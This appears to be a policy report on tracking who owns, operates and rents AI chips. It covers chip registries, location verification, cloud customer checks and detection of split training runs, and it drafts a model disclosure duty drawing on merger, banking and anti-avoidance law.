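When he announced the plan, Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Six days later, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said Malaysia had not received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, and he asked for the shipping manifests. In his first statement, he may have been repeating suspicions. His request for manifests suggests that the government has no easy way to link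 an imported chip to the tenant that brought it in.

An import count reveals a re-export only if someone compares it with the number of chips still in the building. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that electricity use isn't an accurate measure of how many chips remain, because chips don't always draw their rated power. For example, if the chips were drawing 0.5 megawatts, the site could have 1,000 H100s running at about 70 per cent of their rated power or 714 running at full power, so nearly 300 could be missing without anyone noticing.

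Electricity data are more useful for finding large gaps. A site that had imported 33,000 H100s should eventually draw about 23 megawatts for the chips alone. If it drew only 2 megawatts a year later, the operator would need to explain the difference. The chips might still be in their boxes, since Tom's Hardware notes that installation can take a long time. An inspector could check serial numbers to find out, but Johari didn't say whether operators would have to report them or whether anyone would visit the site.

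Colocation is a weakness here too. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, says that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity, and that most data-centre operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A law can override those agreements, but it can't make operators report information they don't have. Malaysia would get better information by requiring tenants to report as well.

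### What a chip registry would record

A chip registry would follow each chip from the factory through every change of owner. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early argument for such tracking. Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to check whether anyone had broken rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the run. This works only if inspectors know about all the chips, so Shavit proposed monitoring the supply chain to stop anyone from stockpiling untracked chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* later suggested an international registry in which chip makers and resellers would report each transfer.

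Registering every advanced AI chip at the factory should be practical because so few companies make them. Each entry would need the chip's serial number, type, location, legal owner and date of last transfer. In Example A, the registry would show 250 H100s under each of four company names. A regulator could look up those names in an ownership register, find the woman behind them and add up the full 15.8 million TPP. If one of the companies sold its chips and dissolved, the same 250 serial numbers would appear under the buyer's name.

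The weak point of a chip registry is that the buyer and seller may both fail to report a sale, even if both are required to. Chip makers could help by refusing repairs and software updates for any chip whose current holder isn't registered. This would put more pressure on a company that wants to use its chips for years than on one that needs them for a month.

A registry of chip transfers, like the monthly shipment reports under the November 2026 export rule, could miss the sale of a company that owns chips, because the chips would keep the same legal owner. The regulator would have to check the names in the registry against company ownership records regularly, not just when a chip is transferred.

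### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon create something close to a registry for exported chips. The *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025), a bill from a Republican congressman, proposes that exported AI chips be able to verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Huizenga then offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

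| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | A mechanism that verifies location | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion to a country of concern, which can include audits or written assurances |
| When the requirement starts | Within 180 days of enactment | Within a year of enactment |
| Reports of problems | Licence holders must report credible information that a chip is in a different place, has gone to a different user or has been tampered with | The Commerce Department may require reports when a check can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted |
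| Government record | Optional, with each chip's location and current end-user | The same |

Both versions let the Commerce Department verify the "ownership and location" of an exported chip, but they only require the record to include the chip's location and current end-user. Neither version defines "end-user", which could mean the data-centre operator that received the chip or the company renting it at the time. To help track ownership, Congress should add the legal owner to the record and define "end-user".

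The amendment also drops the duty to report when a chip goes to a different user, which matters for short-lived companies. Suppose one of the sibling companies in Example A had chips in Malaysia, sold them to a new Malaysian company and then dissolved. The chips would stay in the same racks and pass every location check. The 2025 bill would probably have required a licence holder that learned of the new user to report it, but the amendment might not require anyone to do so.

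The amendment excludes chips in the United States, so its record wouldn't cover a cluster in Virginia or Texas. But the amendment lets the department demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically securing an exported chip. That could include a data-centre operator, which would help if the chip's owner had dissolved.

The measure had a good chance of becoming law by early December 2026. According to unnamed sources in Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, and the text had changed little. The leaders had not yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

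### Why a chip's location doesn't reveal its owner

Huizenga's amendment lists "ping-based location verification" as one acceptable method. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The server then measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

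If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. This is good evidence against smuggling, provided nobody has copied the key. But the chip could be in any of the data centres around Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor.

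A more exact address wouldn't identify the owner either. The four siblings' chips could be in neighbouring racks and give the same location. The three tenants in Example B could come and go without any machine being moved. Ownership depends on contracts and share registers, so a chip can change owners while it is running.

Nvidia has started to require location checks for some customers. On 30 November 2026, it said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Customers install a program that sends technical data from their servers to Nvidia (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Nvidia says the system already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

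The software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, but not on the older H100 generation. Nvidia hasn't given a date for the requirement or explained exactly how auditors will check locations. It should still learn from the software which neocloud has a chip, though not necessarily who owns it or, as TecnoAndroid notes, who is using its processing power.

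### Identifying foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identify its beneficial owners. The proposal used much the same tests for a beneficial owner as FinCEN. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to meet the same requirements.

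The proposal would have covered a gap in the export rules, which don't apply when a Chinese company rents chips that stay in the United States. It would also have reached some American companies with foreign owners. A Delaware company formed by a man in Shanghai no longer has to report him to FinCEN, but if it rented chips, the cloud provider would have had to ask about him. The provider would have kept its records for two years after the account closed, even if the company dissolved.

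It wouldn't have helped with Example B if the owner and her companies were American, because a provider's main duties ended once the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. It also wouldn't have applied to a Norwegian data centre renting out its own chips, a case that the November 2026 export rule can cover.

The department appears never to have finalised the proposal. The proposed duty to identify customers was based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, which appears to remain in force. A separate proposed duty, to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models, was based on President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. The department could probably revive the identity checks without new legislation, but it would need another legal basis for the training reports.

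### Cloud providers as reporting points

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and co-authors, argues that cloud providers should check customers' identities, protect their models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers tell regulators, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines already do similar work by keeping passenger records, checking identities and refusing boarding when the law requires it.

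Heim and co-authors base their case on information that providers already have. Billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its compute. A provider usually can't verify finer details, such as the training data, unless the customer gives it access.

The proposal focuses on customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so most cloud users would not notice it. It would apply to American customers as well as foreign ones, so it would cover the three companies in Example B. It would also cover firms that supply their own compute, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by owning its data centre and claiming to have no customers.

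Providers have reasons to report poorly. They want to keep large customers, and foreign customers may leave if they think an American provider is passing their records to the US government. Heim and co-authors accept that customers could move to countries with weaker rules, and want governments to adopt the scheme together. But a provider is still the best single source on a short-lived company that rents compute, because it knows when the company became a customer, how much compute it used and which account paid the bill.

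The difficulty in checking cloud customers is establishing who they really are. The Vanguard USA, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business. That is just under the 50 per cent at which the US government considers a restricted company the primary user of a data centre. A partner can follow the limit only if it can recognise Chinese-owned companies registered elsewhere, such as in Singapore. If it rents to a reseller, it also has to ask who the reseller's customers are.

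### Detecting a training run split into parts

If providers collect these records, they could search them for signs of compute structuring. Seferis and Fist argue from five assumptions that such a search is likely to work. Some of these assumptions are more plausible than others when the customers are short-lived companies.

| Assumption | How well it holds for short-lived companies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training | It is reasonable for the largest runs, but smaller runs have many more possible hosts |
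| Providers can record each job's hardware, running time and network traffic | Most already collect much of this, but a landlord that only houses machines sees less |
| Providers know which customer runs which job | An ordinary identity check finds the company but may not find its owner |
| Providers can report large jobs to one another or to a central body | They could do this technically, but governments would have to agree on a system |
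| A developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months | This is very likely, because a slower run would produce an outdated model |

The method first classifies each job by comparing its total compute, its speed in operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines with a threshold for each. It labels a job as training if it reaches all three thresholds, and as potential training if it reaches only some. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for a single job's total compute, because a developer could split a run into smaller jobs. Adding meaningless activity to disguise a job doesn't reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that the training needs.

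The method then adds together a customer's possible training jobs if they run one after another, or if they run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. An inspector should look at the customer if the combined compute reaches the legal limit or the combined speed reaches a set level. Seferis and Fist would set that level low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model.

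They don't give a number for the speed, but it is easy to estimate. Three years contain about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At the chip speed in Example B, that is about 2,600 H100s. Each company in the example uses 33,000, more than 12 times as many. Adding up compute by customer wouldn't connect the three companies, but the speed test would flag each one almost as soon as its job started. The speed test is the most useful part of the method for short-lived companies, because closing after 30 days doesn't reduce a job's speed.

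The drawback is a large number of false alarms. Renting 2,600 H100s for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $3.7 million, which many honest AI companies can afford. Seferis and Fist would rather have some unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous run. That is fair if an inspection means answering a few questions about ownership and purpose, but it would be hard to defend if the customer had to stop work for weeks.

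The owner in Example B could avoid the speed test by using 13 companies at the same time instead of three in turn. Each would rent about 2,540 chips, just below the estimated limit, and some would use different providers. To add their work together, the method would need:

- reports from every provider in a common format
- an identifier that is the same for all companies under common control
- records of large data transfers between the companies' jobs.

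The identifier is the hardest of these to create. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could protect privacy by sharing customer identifiers instead of legal names. A central body would have to check who controls each customer before assigning an identifier, and update it when a company is sold. Their paper doesn't explain how to connect separate companies.

Adding up all customers' compute without identifiers would be useless, because a busy cluster serves one customer after another and their combined total would soon pass 10^26 operations even if they were unrelated. Data transfers are a better clue. A large training run normally doesn't need to exchange much data with the outside world, so regular, large updates between two apparently unrelated customers would be suspicious. Handing over a checkpoint could also leave a trace, since a very large file would leave one company's account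 shortly before one of the same size arrived in another.

Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real or simulated workloads. They reason through the ways someone might split or disguise a run, and argue that their rules would catch all of them except splitting it into parts that can train with almost no communication. They note that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. The paper therefore makes a good case for a trial with a few large providers, but it can't show how many split runs the method would miss or how many honest customers it would flag.

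### What each record names

A regulator could link the records by company registration number, chip serial number and data-centre address, if each record included them. For comparison, the table below also covers company ownership registers and the monthly shipment reports under the November 2026 export rule. "Legal owner" means the owner of the chips.

| Record | Legal owner | Beneficial owner | Operator | Renter | How often it is updated |
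|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre reports | Only if the data centre's owner or operator also owns the chips | No | Yes | No | Yearly |
| Malaysia's planned disclosures | Unclear | No sign of this so far | Yes | Large cloud companies, and perhaps other customers | Ongoing, with no interval announced |
| Proposed chip registry | Yes | Only through a link to an ownership register | If the entry for the location includes it | No | At each transfer |
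| Chip Security Act record, as of June 2026 | The government may check, but the record needn't include it | No | Probably, as the end-user | Unclear | Not specified |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Only if the neocloud owns the chips | No | Yes | No | While the software is running |
| US cloud proposal of January 2024 | No | Yes, for foreign customers | Only if the provider runs the data centre | Yes, if foreign | When an account opens, with later updates |
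| Monthly shipment reports | Usually, as the buyer | No, only the ultimate parent | If it is a party to the shipment | No | Monthly, for new shipments |
| UK and EU ownership registers | No, because they don't cover chips | Yes, with gaps | No | No | Within 14 days of a change in the UK, and 28 days in the EU from July 2027 |

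## Writing a disclosure duty that outlasts the company

None of the existing records names the owner, the operator and the renter of the same chips, so a legislature that wants all three would have to write a new disclosure duty. Other laws already contain most of what it would need, though each has weaknesses that a drafter can learn from. American merger law looks through companies that exist for one deal, banking law punishes people who split cash deposits to avoid reporting, and a US property rule required the people handling a sale to report on the company buying.

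### What the duty attaches to

A duty attached to the company is the simplest, because companies already file with a registry. It also covers everything the company does, but it is hard to enforce once the company no longer exists. A duty attached to the chips lasts as long as they do, but it doesn't cover renters, who own no chips, and it can miss a sale of the company that owns the chips.

A duty attached to the transaction applies when someone gets control of the compute. At least two parties are present then, and one of them usually stays in business. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects ownership reports, took this approach to residential property. Its rule covered transfers of homes to companies and certain trusts when no lender with anti-money-laundering duties financed the transfer, according to Ballard Spahr's *FinCEN’s Residential Real Estate Rulemaking Vacated*. Berger Singerman's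 *Federal Court Vacates FinCEN Real Estate Reporting Rule* (2026) explains that the people who handled the closing had to report the buyer's beneficial owners. If a company bought one house and dissolved a month later, a title agent or lawyer would still have had to report who was behind it.

The rule took effect on 1 March 2026, and a federal court in Texas vacated it nationwide on 19 March. The law FinCEN relied on permits reports of "suspicious transactions", and the court found that FinCEN hadn't explained why home purchases without a loan are suspicious as a category. Nobody has to file unless a higher court restores the rule. FinCEN appealed on 11 May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. A federal judge in Florida had earlier upheld the rule, and Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN’s Residential Real Estate Reporting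 Rule Vacated Nationwide* warned that the duties could return at short notice.

The court objected to FinCEN's authority, not to reporting at the point of sale. A compute law should therefore authorise the reports directly rather than rely on a general power to ask about suspicious deals. It should also set a minimum transaction size. The property rule had no minimum price, as Dinsmore's *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule* notes. According to Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*, the Texas court thought the rule covered an immense category of transactions.

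A transaction is the best trigger for a duty to disclose who owns compute, provided the report also lists the company and the chips. To fill the obvious gaps, existing owners would also report once when the law takes effect, and a sale of the company would count as a transaction even if the chips stay where they are.

### Which companies to add up

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before large acquisitions. The threshold is $133.9 million and the usual waiting period is 30 days, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* (2026). The Act applies to a "person", which means an ultimate parent and everything it controls. The ultimate parent can be a human being, so a woman who owns four companies counts as one person together with those companies.

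The parent can't exclude a company by leaving it out of the group's accounts. LegalFix's *§ 801.11*, a copy of the rule on measuring a person's size, gives the example of a group whose financial statements omit two subsidiaries. The parent has to recalculate its sales and assets to include both.

Merger law makes it much easier for a new company to avoid filing if nobody controls it. For most deals worth up to $535.5 million, the parties have to file only if they are also above a certain size. If no one holds 50 per cent of the new company, it is its own ultimate parent. If it also has no regular balance sheet, its size excludes the cash it is about to spend. In one of the rule's examples, a new company borrows $105 million and buys assets for $100 million. It counts as a $5 million company, below the basic minimum of $10 million, and doesn't have to file. In staff letters published by the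 FTC (1985) and the FTC (1987), lawyers confirm this treatment for their clients.

This may be reasonable in merger law, because a new company with borrowed cash doesn't yet compete with anyone. It would be a serious mistake in a compute law, because a month-old company that borrows $30 million for 1,000 H100s would count as having nothing until the chips arrived. The law should measure what the group will have after the transaction. It could also copy the merger rule set out in CustomsMobile's *§ 802.41*, under which the founders of a joint company file and the new company need not. Founders exist before the company does, so they can't claim they had no time to report.

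Common control doesn't cover every arrangement. In the 1980s some investors had an investment bank buy shares in a target company for them. The bank could later sell the shares to the investor, or the investor could demand them. Because the bank and the investor were unrelated, a literal reading of the rules didn't require their holdings to be added together. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent and obtained settlements, including $750,000 from Donald Trump, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's review of the cases.

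A compute law should therefore also count chips that one company holds for another. Under a wide definition, though, honest firms may not know which group they belong to. Two start-ups with the same investor, for instance, have no right to see each other's contracts. The law should count unrelated companies' chips together only if one company holds chips for the other or they are training the same model.

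### How far back to look

Existing look-back periods vary widely. Banks add up a customer's cash over one business day, while other businesses that receive cash must add up related payments over 12 months. Merger rules generally combine asset purchases that a buyer makes from the same seller within 180 days.

For compute, 24 months would be a sensible period. Seferis and Fist, who proposed the method for detecting split training runs, expect a developer to want a finished model within about 18 months. With a shorter period, a group could close one company and wait for its chips to stop being counted while the model was still useful.

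The drafter also has to decide how to count chips over those months. If 250 chips pass through four sibling companies in turn, adding each company's holding gives 1,000, although the group never had more than 250. Counting each chip once, by serial number, avoids this. Chips the group says it has sold are harder to count, because the sale may be a sham. A fair solution is to keep counting them for 24 months unless an unrelated buyer confirms that it has them. An honest seller can easily get that confirmation, and the regulator learns where the chips went.

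Training compute doesn't need a look-back period. It is counted per model, so each developer should report all the compute used to train the model, however long ago training began.

### Reporting before chips or weights change hands

Merger law requires companies to file before a deal because two businesses are difficult to separate once they have combined. The same argument applies to compute, especially to a model's weights (the values set in training), since a company can copy them in hours and no one can be sure of recovering every copy.

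The 30-day wait in merger law would be too long here. Renting the cluster in Example B costs about $1.6 million a day. If the operator had to keep it idle for a month, the wait would cost as much as one company's whole rental. Five working days' notice, with no need for approval, would usually cost nothing because the parties can file while they negotiate. The regulator couldn't complete an investigation in five days, but it could identify whom to question and ask the operator to preserve its records.

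Merger rules also exempt transfers between companies with the same owner. A compute law should not copy that exemption, because it would cover every handover in Example B. A short notice with the names, the date and the serial numbers or model would be enough.

The duty should define "transfer" to include giving another company a usable copy of a model's weights, whatever the contract calls it. Storing an encrypted backup with a cloud provider wouldn't count. A definition limited to sales would miss licences. In December 2025 NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence to the technology of the chip designer Groq and hired many of its key employees. The companies made no HSR filing, because the FTC has long held that a nonexclusive licence isn't an asset. HSF Kramer argues that this was lawful, since Groq stayed in business and could still license its technology to others. Under a sales-only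 definition, Company 1 in Example B could license its checkpoint to Company 2 without disclosing it, and Company 2 would then have everything it needed.

A daily penalty also has to keep running against the owner after the company closes, or it will be too small to deter her. Failing to file under HSR can cost $53,088 a day, according to BCLP's *The Perils of Ignoring the HSR Act*. Over 30 days that comes to about $1.6 million, or one day's rent in Example B.

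### Who answers after the company dissolves

The law already lets people pursue a dissolved company for a time.

| | How long a claim can survive | What the owners can usually lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Three years after dissolution, or longer if a court extends the period. A case that starts in time can continue to its end | What they received when the company paid out its remaining assets |
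| Delaware limited liability company (LLC) | Until the company files a certificate of cancellation. After that, a court must first set the certificate aside, for example because the company made no provision for its debts | A payout that they knew was improper, generally for three years |
| UK company | A court can restore the company for six years after dissolution, and without a time limit for personal injury claims | Little beyond what they put in, unless they took an unlawful payout or misused the company |

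The type of company matters a lot. Many special-purpose vehicles in the United States are LLCs, so a regulator may not have the three years that Delaware allows for corporations. In the UK, a restored company is treated as if it had never been dissolved, so a claimant can sue it in the ordinary way. Creditors, anyone with a possible legal claim, and the responsible government minister can apply to restore it. A compute law should add the regulator to that list.

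These periods are long enough for a regulator that finds out six months after a training run, but the claim may recover nothing. Each company in Example B spends its $48 million on rent, so it has nothing left to distribute to its owners, who generally aren't liable if they received no distribution.

Buying the chips doesn't normally make the buyer responsible for what the seller did either. American courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, if the deal was a fraud or a merger in all but name, or if the new company merely continues the old one. Company 2 might fit the last exception, but a court would need months to decide. The compute law should require whoever takes over the chips or the weights to obtain the earlier records and answer questions about them.

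A disclosure law should also place the duty directly on the people who control the company. US tax law does this with payroll taxes. If a company withholds tax from wages and doesn't pass it on, the government can recover the full amount from the individuals who were responsible for paying it and wilfully failed to do so. The UK government can also have a director of a dissolved company disqualified from running others, if it applies to a court within three years of the dissolution.

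The case against personal liability is that it frightens off honest directors and small investors. The law can limit that risk by covering only people who control the company and making them responsible for reporting, keeping records and answering questions, but not for everything the model later does.

### Following people from one company to the next

A disclosure duty on individuals is more useful if someone notices when they start another company. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) proposes that AI export policy track the officers, controlling owners and named beneficiaries of restricted companies as well as the companies themselves, so that a new name wouldn't hide a business's link to a restricted company.

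The proposal draws on the think tank's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. Spyware vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used one to reach European customers. Founders and staff also moved to new companies after their old ones attracted attention. This is useful evidence that a list of company names goes out of date quickly, though it concerns software vendors, not chip buyers.

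The Atlantic Council also wants ownership disclosed throughout the chain of AI resellers and business customers. That would help where a reseller stands between a data centre and the company that trains the model. The Council suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule as a first step, but this is a weak starting point while the rule remains suspended.

Tracking individuals creates problems that tracking companies doesn't. People share names, and an engineer shouldn't become suspect because a former employer broke the law. The list should cover only those who controlled a company or signed its reports, and entries should expire after perhaps five years unless a court extends them. A careful owner could still avoid the list by putting a relative's name on the next company.

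Merger enforcement offers a narrower method. In July 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device company accused of avoiding a merger filing. Edwards must now give notice before it buys certain competitors, "directly or indirectly, through subsidiaries or otherwise". According to BCLP, this requirement lasts five years and applies even to deals far below the normal threshold. A compute regulator could seek similar orders against owners caught evading disclosure, and write them to bind those owners at any company they formed next.

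Companies may one day form and dissolve with little human involvement. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and humans would own. It could hold property, including compute, and make contracts in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and a national registry would list the A-corp's owners and let others check the certificate within milliseconds.

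The instant check would help a data centre that has to decide quickly whether to accept a new customer. But one person could own hundreds of A-corps, so the registry would also have to group them by owner. Arbel and colleagues want each action to be traceable to an identifiable human, but naming a nominee would defeat this as easily as it does in an ordinary company register. They list evasion by switching identities among the objections they have to answer.

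### Who keeps the records

A company can keep its own records more cheaply than anyone else, but it can't be relied on to keep them after it dissolves. The new EU ownership rules deal with this by requiring a named person to keep the information for five years. A compute law could extend this duty to contracts, chip lists, training totals and answers to the regulator. The named person should be in the country and should agree in writing, since otherwise a company could name someone without their knowledge.

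Suppliers should keep their own copies of the reports, and the regulator should hold them as well. But government archives aren't permanent either. FinCEN, for example, plans to delete ownership reports. The states suing over that plan allege that FinCEN gave the public no chance to comment, according to an article by the law firm Sheppard on Legal 500. The compute law should itself set a minimum retention period so that the regulator can't shorten it.

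Keeping copies in three places costs more and increases the risk of theft. Full training logs are large and commercially sensitive, so only the named person should keep them. The regulator needs only the reports and a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs, a short code that would show whether anyone had changed them later.

### A clause against avoidance

Even if the law is drafted carefully, someone will find an arrangement it doesn't mention. Merger law covers such arrangements with a general rule that any device used to avoid filing "shall be disregarded", and the government applies the law to "the substance of the transaction".

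An example in LegalFix's *§ 801.90* resembles a split order of chips. An owner sells twenty hardware stores, each a separate company, to one buyer. The parties sign five contracts for $12 million each and complete them on five successive days. Each contract was below the threshold when the example was written, but the rule treats them as one sale of $60 million.

A buyer can use a new company to avoid filing. In 1987 the British construction group Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, just under the $15 million filing threshold at the time. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions, in which none of the three held 50 per cent. The partnership had no parent and no balance sheet, so it bought more Koppers shares without filing. In August 1992, more than three years after the partnership's shares had reached their final owners, the government sued Beazer, which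 paid $760,000. Because the case was against Beazer, it didn't matter whether the partnership still existed.

In 2016 Toshiba wanted the money from selling its medical business to Canon before its financial year ended on 31 March. A special-purpose company bought all the voting shares for $900, while Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options to take over the rest. The special-purpose company was to give up the business later for a fixed fee, so it had nothing to gain or lose from how the business performed. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle the resulting case.

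Toshiba had an honest reason for hurrying, since it was in financial trouble. FTC staff said that this was no defence, because the benefit came from delaying the filing. A structure that saves tax and happens to avoid a filing is different, because the benefit comes from the tax saving. Asking where the benefit comes from also works well for chips. If four companies exist because lenders offer cheaper loans that way, the benefit has nothing to do with reporting, but if they exist to keep each one below 12 million TPP, the benefit comes from avoiding reporting.

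The rule doesn't make a small purchase reportable, even if the buyer chose the amount to avoid filing, because the purchase really is that small. A group that stops at 750 H100s, with 11.9 million TPP, has obeyed Example A's rule. But a side agreement can change the result. In the Edwards case, a company paid $115 million for a business, below the $119.5 million threshold, and invested $25 million in the seller at the same time. The FTC added the two amounts together, and the buyer and seller agreed to pay $12 million, a record for a failure to file, while denying any wrongdoing.

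HSF Kramer objects that the staff's test oversimplifies the question. The firm would look for signs such as an agent with no stake in the assets, payment in full before the filing, or ownership that changes afterwards. For compute, the equivalents might be a renter whose bills someone else pays, a checkpoint that always ends up with the same person, or a series of identical 30-day contracts. A list like this gives companies more warning of what the regulator will question. The regulator could also answer questions in advance, so that lenders don't have to guess whether their usual structures are safe.

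Banking law makes it a crime to try to evade a reporting requirement. GovInfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from causing a bank to miss a report on cash above $10,000 in a day "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. Someone with $18,000 who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid a report commits a crime, even if they earned the money legally. The same deposits are lawful if the person simply earned $9,000 on each day. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

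The merger rule gets the missing report filed, while the cash rule deters people from trying to avoid filing. A compute law can use both, with a civil clause that lets the regulator ignore an arrangement made to avoid reporting and a criminal offence only for those who knowingly set one up.

### A model duty

The clauses below combine these choices. They use Example A's threshold of 12 million TPP, which is 758 H100s, for owners and renters alike.

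1. Anyone who will own or rent more than 12 million TPP of AI chips must report at least five working days before the purchase or rental that takes them past that amount. The report names the beneficial owners, the ultimate parent, the source of the money, the data centre and the chips' serial numbers.
2. The total includes chips of all companies under common control, of anyone who holds chips for them, and of anyone who trains the same model with them. Chips sold in the past 24 months still count unless an unrelated buyer confirms that it has them.
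3. Before supplying more than 1 million TPP to a customer, a seller or data-centre operator must obtain a receipt for the customer's report. If the customer doesn't have to report, a named individual must sign a statement of its owners and its group's total. The supplier sends the statement to the regulator.
4. A group that has passed the threshold stays covered until 24 months after it falls below. It must give five working days' notice before another company takes control of its chips, of one of its companies, or of a copy of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This includes transfers within the group.
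5. A covered group that trains a model must report the model it started from and all the training compute behind it.
6. The people who control a company share its duties and keep them after it dissolves. Whoever takes over its chips or models must obtain the earlier records and answer questions about them.
7. Before it dissolves, a company must file a final report and name a person in the country who has agreed to keep its records for six years. The regulator keeps its copies for at least as long.
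8. The regulator ignores any arrangement with a main purpose of avoiding or delaying a report, and applies the duty to the substance. Knowingly setting up such an arrangement, or signing a false statement, is an offence.

The 1 million TPP figure in clause 3 (about 64 H100s, or eight servers) is necessary because a supplier can't see what a customer's sister companies have bought elsewhere.

### Examples A and B under the model duty

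| | Example A: four siblings with 250 H100s each | Example B: three tenants of a 33,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Due before the fourth purchase, which raises the owner's total from 11.9 to 15.8 million TPP | Due from each company before its first day, because each rents 522 million TPP |
| Supplier's check | Three signed statements and one receipt, all with the same owner | The operator can't hand over the cluster without a receipt |
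| Transfers | If one sibling sells its chips, the regulator learns who is buying them | The owner must give notice of both checkpoint handovers |
| Earlier training | Reported only if the siblings train a model | Company 3 reports the 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP that it inherits |
| After dissolution | The owner and the buyer answer for the sold chips | The owner answers the questions that arrive on day 40 |

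In Example B the capacity threshold matters most, because it applies from the first day, however long the company lasts. To keep each company below it, the owner would need 44 companies renting at the same time. Each would have to give the operator a signed statement, and the owner would have to hide her control in all 44 statements.

Example A depends more on the owner's honesty. If she put a friend's name on the fourth company, the statements would show 750 chips under her name and 250 under the friend's. The regulator would have to notice that the same account had paid for all 1,000. That is why the report has to include the source of the money, and clause 3's statement probably should too.

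### What still escapes

Suppose the shares of Company 2 belong to a company in a country that doesn't answer foreign regulators and keeps its company register closed. The shareholding company's only director is a local man who signs whatever he receives. He passes the operator's check because his passport is real. The regulator has a name, a contract and a checkpoint, but it can't find out who gives the director instructions. The operator's records would still show a cluster of the same size running before and after, and the inherited training would connect the three companies, but neither would identify the owner.

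A legislature could bar such customers altogether, but that would also exclude honest companies from those countries. Requiring a bond would be more moderate. Foreign companies that import goods into the United States generally need an agent there and a bond from an American surety, which pays if the importer doesn't. A bond of 10 per cent on a $48 million rental would be $4.8 million. The surety would want to know who stood behind the customer before taking that risk, and it might be better able to find out than the data centre.

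The model duty doesn't help if the cluster itself is in the uncooperative country and no supplier has a presence elsewhere. Only export controls on the chips would affect that case. The duty also won't reveal a copied model if both sides keep quiet, and it doesn't apply to anyone who actually stays at 757 H100s.

### Cost, confidentiality and false alarms

Most financing vehicles would have little extra to do. A group like CoreWeave could file one report that lists all its borrowing subsidiaries, and update the report when it adds another. The Hyperion joint venture owns no chips, so Meta would report the hardware. If a vehicle owned chips and leased them to xAI, both companies would report them, but the serial numbers would prevent double counting.

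Lenders would have a stronger objection to giving notice before a transfer, because they want to seize the collateral as soon as a borrower defaults. Merger law exempts creditors who acquire property by foreclosing on a genuine loan, and a compute law could let them report a few days after foreclosing. Pledging chips as collateral for a loan shouldn't count as a transfer.

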